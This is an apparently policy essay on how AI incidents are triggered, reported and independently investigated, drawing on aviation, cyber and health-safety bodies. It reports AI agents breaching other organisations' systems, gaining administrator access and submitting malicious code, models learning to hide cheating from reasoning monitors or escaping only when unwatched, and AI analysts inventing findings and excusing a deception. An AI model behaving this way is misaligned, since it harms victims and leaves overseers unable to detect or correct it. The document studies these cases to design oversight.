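If a test is worth $500,000 to a company and costs $200,000 to run, and a bad result would lead to an investigation costing the company $2 million, the company gains from testing only if the chance of a bad result is below 15%. The rule therefore discourages the tests most likely to find a problem, which are the ones the public most needs.

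Developers also have other reasons to look for problems. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic checked its own logs after OpenAI's disclosure in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. That search missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No incident law required this search, so a reporting duty does not always make companies avoid looking for incidents. Yet the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and was found only after OpenAI's disclosure and METR's involvement.

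Arnold and Llerena's argument is therefore a sound criticism of optional assessments but a weak reason to have no reporting duty. They propose minimum requirements, which stop a company from skipping the test. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, which would lower R. Such reports would help officials follow trends, but they wouldn't work as an investigation trigger, because investigators have to know which company to visit.

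### Does it reward models that hide?

A commentator on the FRONTIER Act raised a different worry about the bill, which would probably require developers to report every escape from a test environment. A developer could stop the reports by training away a model's tendency to escape, or the training could produce a model that tries to escape only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see fewer reports in either case.

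An experiment supports part of this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning but continued to cheat. However, the experiment tested a training method that a legal duty to report does not require developers to use.

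The bill also does not fine a developer for an escape. An escape harms the developer indirectly, through bad publicity or an extra assessment, and the developer would have commercial reasons to suppress visible escapes even without the law. Removing the duty to report would end the reports without removing that pressure. It would be better to require the developer to state in each report how it corrected the model and whether it trained the model against the monitor that caught the escape. The developer should also keep at least one detection method out of training, so it can check whether the behaviour has stopped or only become harder to see. Officials should not treat a fall in reports as proof of safety until someone has made that check.

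### How well the countermeasures work

Reports from victims and outsiders are inexpensive, and the company can't easily suppress them. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did that an agent had attacked it. But victims can report only what they recognise, and Philadelphia's police could not tell that a spam message came from an AI model. Logs can reveal incidents that victims miss, if the law requires companies to keep and search them. Large searches are feasible: Anthropic's wider search used an automated filter to select 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. However, a model may overlook or excuse misbehaviour like its own. A regulator should plant some known incidents in the logs to measure how many the search finds.

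Audits can estimate how many events nobody has reported. Suppose a company reports 60 incidents, outsiders independently find 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The company has reported half of the outsiders' incidents, so if it reports others at the same rate, the total is:

60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 40 that are on neither list. Rosenman and colleagues used a version of this method for injuries. The method tends to underestimate the total if dramatic incidents are likely to appear on both lists, as they probably would for AI.

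A catch-all clause, like the one for poorly understood events in American nuclear rules, covers activity that has moved outside the definitions. But it also brings back official discretion and gives companies less certainty. A catch-all that opens a short first inquiry is therefore safer than one that requires a full investigation.

Penalties for concealment have to be large compared with what a company gains by concealing an incident. NHTSA can charge up to $27,874 per violation per day, so 110 reports that were each 100 days late could in theory cost about $307 million. But the law caps the penalty for a related series of violations at about $139 million, roughly half of Tesla's average daily revenue in 2024. For a company that expects a one in ten chance of being caught, even the maximum penalty is an expected cost of about $14 million. Penalties should rise with the company's revenue.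 They should also be much lower for honest lateness than for concealment, since a company that faces the same fine either way has little reason to come forward. Safe harbours can widen the difference between the two penalties.

The list of triggers also needs regular revision, because companies learn which incidents fall just outside it. NHTSA has amended its order three times, and the current version expires after three years unless the agency renews it. The 2025 changes show that revisions can narrow a rule as well as widen it. Before changing an AI trigger, an agency should therefore apply the old and new wording to past incidents and publish which ones the change would add or remove.

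## Making investigators independent and giving them access

Even a trigger that nobody can manipulate will lead to a poor investigation if the company chooses the investigators or controls what they see. Investigators can also be only partly independent of a company. For example, METR took no payment for reviewing the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI selected the reviewers and limited their questions.

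### Six tests of independence

To protect investigators' independence, a statute or contract should specify who appoints them, who pays them, who sets the scope of the investigation, who can compel evidence and who controls publication. It should also specify whether the investigator can be the company's regulator, since a regulator that approved a model or missed an early warning would be investigating its own conduct.

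The table gives one point for passing a test and half a point for partly passing it. The private verifier is the kind the FRONTIER Act would license, and the standing board resembles the NTSB.

| Test | Company-invited inquiry | Licensed private verifier | Regulator | Standing board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | 0: the company | ½: the company, from a licensed list | 1: the state | 1: the state |
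| Who pays? | ½: the company, unless the investigators refuse payment | 0: the company | 1: the public | 1: the public |
| Who sets the scope? | 0: the company, by agreement | ½: the law, but for safeguards and not causes | 1: the regulator | 1: the board |
| Who can compel evidence? | 0: nobody | ½: the government, if the company refuses access | 1: the regulator | 1: the board |
| Who controls publication? | 0: the company can remove material | ½: the company redacts, but an official can review this | 1: the regulator | 1: the board |
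| Does the investigator also regulate? | 1: no | 1: no | 0: yes | 1: no |
| Total | 1½ | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The totals are only a rough guide, because the importance of each test varies from case to case. If a regulator's own mistake contributed to an incident, its one failure in the table could matter more than its five passes. The table measures independence from the company, not from politicians, and even a board that passes every test depends on politicians for its members and budget.

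### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the NTSB, in May 2021 to review major hacks. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, the president ordered the board to start with SolarWinds, a Russian operation that had used an American company's software to get into government agencies. The board never carried out that review.

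An executive order cannot grant subpoena power or allocate money, so the board had neither, and it had no full-time staff. Its 15 unpaid members were eight officials and seven people from the private sector. Rob Silvers, an undersecretary at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), chaired it, and a Google security executive was vice chair. DHS told the board to examine a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, instead of the SolarWinds hack. Silvers said that others had already studied SolarWinds closely, but none of their reports drew on the account of a whistleblower who said Microsoft had long known about a flaw the hackers used. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that officials did not want to document the government's own negligence.

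GAO's auditors first found that the board had not done what the president ordered. After DHS objected, the auditors accepted the Log4j report and a secret White House review as substitutes, though they had not seen the White House review. A duty to investigate is therefore weak if the body responsible can argue that other work was an adequate substitute.

The board's third review was much more successful. It examined how Chinese hackers had read senior American officials' emails through Microsoft's systems in 2023. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes its conclusions that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft cooperated voluntarily and promised to carry out all the recommendations. Greene (2025), in *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, notes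 that Microsoft's chief executive then told all staff to put security first. Greene led the team that drafted the executive order and later sat on the board, so is partly defending a body he helped create, but the report was plainly critical of Microsoft.

Even so, Greene wants the board to have a limited power to compel evidence. Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate because it sells a lot of software to the government, but another company might refuse.

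Six members, three of them from industry, stepped aside from the Microsoft review, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, still complained about having competitors on the board. DHS's rule required members to withdraw if a review examined products made by their employers or their employers' competitors. Because the few frontier developers all compete with one another, the same rule on an AI board would exclude their employees from almost every case, and it would be simpler not to give those employees seats.

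The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, when the Trump administration dismissed its members. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* reports that a memo of 20 January 2025 ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees. The memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). Four senators asked for the board's return that May (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). By September 2025 the administration had kept the executive order establishing the board but appointed nobody to it. In February 2026, *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) described the board as dissolved.

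Greene thinks the biggest mistake was attaching the board to CISA, the agency that helps companies defend themselves against hackers. During Salt Typhoon, hacked companies feared that anything they told CISA would reach the board. Some were more comfortable talking to criminal investigators. An AI investigator should therefore be separate from any agency that helps developers contain an incident or test their models.

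The board would score about three on the six tests, no better than a private verifier. It could not compel evidence, and it depended on one department for its members, resources and choice of cases.

DHS's draft *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have fixed some of these problems by giving the board permanent staff and subpoena power and letting it open a review by a two-thirds vote. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would still have appointed every member, only federal members could have voted on a subpoena, and the board could not have subpoenaed a government body. The draft would not have answered Wyden's concern. No one in Congress had introduced it when ProPublica wrote about it in 2024.

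Egan and Nie propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members, dedicated funding and subpoena power. It would start by investigating AI's role in cyberattacks. Their outline does not include a way to stop a new administration from dismissing the members. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argues that only a body insulated from "both market tumult and government turnover" can take a long view. Fixed terms set by statute help, but do not guarantee that members can stay. NTSB members serve five-year terms, yet President Trump removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

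### England's plan to put investigators inside a regulator

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients without assigning blame. It became a separate public body in 2023, when the maternity programme went to the health regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC). The government now wants to move HSSIB there too. In July 2025 ministers accepted a recommendation to make it "a discrete branch" of the CQC (UK Parliament). In July 2026 MPs in committee debated the part of the Health Bill that would abolish HSSIB (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*). The Commons was still considering the bill in September.

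HSSIB's work depends on a "safe space", a legal protection that keeps what staff tell investigators confidential. After the merger, those investigators would work for the CQC, which can prosecute hospitals. The CQC also has a legal duty to act on information it receives, and an MP in the debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* asked whether people would still trust the protection. The bill containing the merger would also give the CQC up to five years, instead of three, to bring proceedings over unsafe care, according to the government's fact sheet, *Health Bill*.

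The CQC has warned that it could find itself arguing against itself in the High Court (HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*). The court can order HSSIB to disclose protected material if the interests of justice require it, so one part of the merged body might ask for a statement while another tried to withhold it.

Healthcare Management reports that ministers reply that the bill explicitly preserves the safe space. HSSIB (2026) has focused on keeping its investigations separate from regulation within the CQC. Some MPs wanted stronger guarantees, including an operationally independent committee to oversee investigations and a duty on the government to fund them. The Health Foundation, a charity, says ministers still need to explain how the transfer would simplify the system while keeping the focus on patient safety.

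A government setting up an AI investigator will also be tempted to merge it with a regulator, because regulators already employ people who understand the technology. If it cannot afford two bodies, it should at least give the investigators their own budget and files, and bar them from passing statements to enforcement staff. Investigators also need the freedom to choose cases beyond those a trigger requires. An HSSIB witness told MPs that it would be concerning if someone told the body not to investigate something (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*). HSSIB recently used this freedom to open an investigation into ambient voice technology, which uses AI to listen to consultations and draft notes (Taylor, 2026, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*).

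### Letting the manufacturer help

The NTSB makes up for its small staff by using experts from the companies it is investigating. Under its party system, it invites organisations whose products, employees or operations were involved in an accident to supply technical specialists. These specialists work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. An engineer from an engine manufacturer might help take apart a failed engine while representatives of the airline and the pilots' union watch. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. Parties can propose findings at the end, but they do not write the report or vote on the cause.

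The manufacturer's engineers know the design better than anyone in government, and they can start fixing a fault as soon as they find it. But the manufacturer may also be facing lawsuits, and as a party to the investigation it sees the evidence early and can try to steer the group towards someone else's mistake. The research organisation RAND warned the NTSB about this conflict of interest in 1999. Families of the dead cannot be parties, so nobody in the group represents them.

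The NTSB can punish a party that abuses its position. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in California because the company had released information about the crash. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to evidence about the Alaska Airlines panel after the company discussed the investigation with reporters.

Letting companies take part in air crash investigations works partly because their interests conflict. If Boeing blames the airline's mechanics, the airline's experts are there to object. After an AI incident, the developer may be the only party that understands the model. The investigator could let the developer's engineers explain the training and the test environment, but should have its own staff select the transcripts and run the experiments. It could also invite the victim, since victims may have their own records of an attack, as Hugging Face's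 engineers did. Rival developers have the right skills, but they would gain access to a competitor's secrets and might benefit from an unfavourable finding.

### Verifiers that the developer hires

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, relies on private verifiers, whose independence would depend heavily on the bill's conflict-of-interest rules. To get a licence, a verifier would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. It would also have to disclose its funding sources and check its staff for conflicts. The government would have to revoke the licence if a material change compromised the verifier's independence. GAO would report every year on how independent the verifiers were in practice.

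The bill leaves the details to later regulations. It is more specific about a separate annual audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

Verifiers would still have an incentive to please their clients, because these rules allow a developer that dislikes a critical verifier to hire a different one next time. The FRONTIER Act could adapt the remedy that worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat by having officials assign verifiers at random, pay them from a levy on developers and recheck some of their work.

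Other provisions encourage verifiers to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it adequately. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, with a description of any limits on its access. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Few firms could afford to verify a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage without some protection, but this much would leave a merely careless verifier at little risk beyond the loss of its licence.

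After a critical safety incident, officials could order an extra report from "a licensed" verifier. That wording arguably lets them choose one that the developer has not hired. They should do so, because a verifier that recently approved the safeguards has a stake in how their failure is explained.

### Whether courts may use what investigators learn

Legally protecting what people tell investigators encourages candour, but it can also keep evidence from victims who need it to win compensation, prosecutors who need it to convict, and defendants who may need it to prove their innocence.

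In transport accidents, American law treats investigators' conclusions differently from the facts they collect. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report in a lawsuit for damages, but lawyers can use the factual records and question investigators about what they observed. Families who sue must therefore prove the cause again with their own experts, which is expensive but possible.

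English courts weigh the interests for and against disclosing accident investigators' material case by case. After a display aircraft crashed at Shoreham in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police asked for the investigators' material. The High Court released film from the cockpit but refused to release the pilot's statements to investigators. The film would have existed without an investigation, but the pilot might not have spoken without a promise of confidentiality. The same distinction would suit AI. Courts should have access to a model's original logs, but an engineer's confidential interview should have strong protection.

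Reports by Australia's new Cyber Incident Review Board may not apportion blame or provide a way to determine liability. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) argues that this will stop the board from stating plainly that a company neglected security. Uren prefers the rule for Australian transport reports, which keeps them out of civil and criminal proceedings but leaves investigators freer to describe bad decisions. The American report on Microsoft would have been much less effective if its investigators had been forbidden to criticise the company.

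Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect companies more broadly. Nobody could use a developer's report, or material the developer had created solely to prepare it, against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Governments also could not use the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The bill makes exceptions for dealing with a risk to public safety and for enforcing the reporting duty. Victims and prosecutors could still use evidence they had obtained independently.

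Under this protection, a company could keep its most candid analysis from a victim's lawyer by carrying out its whole internal inquiry "solely" to prepare the report. The bill also protects a late or evasive report as much as a prompt and honest one, although the developer could be fined for breaking the reporting rules.

DHS's draft for the cyber board offered companies a better incentive to cooperate. It protected evidence that they handed over voluntarily or on request, but not evidence that the board had to subpoena.

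Kara's proposal at GovAI to pilot safe harbours is sensible because nobody knows how much a given level of protection increases candour. A pilot could cover near misses first, because they have no victims whose claims the protection might weaken. It should protect only reports that arrive on time and prove substantially complete, and it should leave logs and other existing records open to the courts. When an incident injures someone, a judge should be able to release even a confidential statement if a fair trial depends on it.

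### What investigators need from the developer

Legal independence is of little use to investigators who cannot reconstruct what a model did. The review of the Hugging Face breach gives a good idea of what they need.

- **Logs that the agents cannot alter.** OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out. OpenAI had also erased an earlier message board on 6 July while repairing the system, before the attack began. A duty to preserve evidence should therefore start with the near miss.
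- **A way to check that the records are complete.** Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Any investigator can compare two sets of records in this way.
- **The exact model, in working order.** This includes its prompts, tools and safeguards. The reviewers could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. A law should require developers to keep the software needed to run a stored model, and a secure place to run it.
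- **Enough computing power.** OpenAI eventually let the reviewers process 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, ten times the original limit. It also had to switch off filters that had blocked their analysis of hacking. An agency will need a budget for computing or a right to use the developer's machines. If it uses the developer's machines, it should prevent the developer from watching the queries, which would reveal what the investigators suspect.
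- **Interviews that the company does not arrange.** In March 2024 the NTSB's chairwoman told senators that Boeing had not supplied the names of the 25 people on the team that handled door panels. Boeing provided them soon afterwards. Investigators need a power to summon staff, and staff need to be able to attend without a manager or the company's lawyer.
- **Security clearances.** Evidence may include unpublished hacking techniques, weapons information or intelligence about a foreign government. DHS's draft required outside members of the cyber board to hold clearances. These can take months to obtain, so investigators should have them before an incident.

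Investigators may also not know which company to approach. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not name the agent's developer. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.

The statute needs a specific provision giving investigators access to user conversations. DHS's draft would not have allowed its subpoenas to override the federal law that protects stored communications. A clear statutory right of access would spare investigators from having to answer the argument that OpenAI made, and lost, over the Tumbler Ridge conversations.

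### Finding experts and checking what models read

Few people can investigate a frontier model, and most of them learned how at a frontier developer. Many own shares in a former employer, have close friends at a developer or hope to work for one. People at independent organisations such as METR have fewer financial ties but depend on developers for access to models. A rule that excluded everyone with any connection to a developer might leave no competent investigators.

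Banning the most serious conflicts of interest and disclosing the rest is more practical than banning them all. Investigators could sell their shares in AI companies, stay out of cases about a company they had left within the past two years, and agree not to join a company for a year after investigating it. The agency would have to pay well enough to attract people under these rules. It could also train specialists from other fields. An experienced accident investigator already knows how to interview witnesses and test competing explanations, and can work with a machine learning expert.

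Silvers defended the cyber board's unpaid part-time members partly because a new agency would be very expensive and could take scarce experts from elsewhere in government. Those are real drawbacks, but part-time members also have other employers, which is why so many had to step aside. Greene suggests letting the board add temporary voting members for particular cases. An AI agency could keep a small permanent staff and a list of vetted specialists, so it would not have to start checking for conflicts of interest after an incident.

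Even a larger team of investigators could not read everything, which is why the reviewers at OpenAI left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. But one of their AI analysts missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In the case where a summary obscured a deception, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description. A second analyst, asked to check the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

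Both analysts ran on the same model, so the second was a poor check on the first. A model from another developer would be less likely to share its blind spots, though the company under investigation may not want a competitor's system to process its secrets. Investigators could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. Egan and Nie write that the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, but warn that they are much easier to misuse. Investigators would therefore have to isolate them carefully.

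Even when investigators use several models, people still need to read some of the evidence. Investigators should read a random sample of transcripts in full before they see any AI summary, then compare their notes with the summary. They should also read the original passages behind every important finding. If the models and the investigators often disagree about the sample, the final report should give the rate of disagreement and treat conclusions that rest only on the models as provisional.
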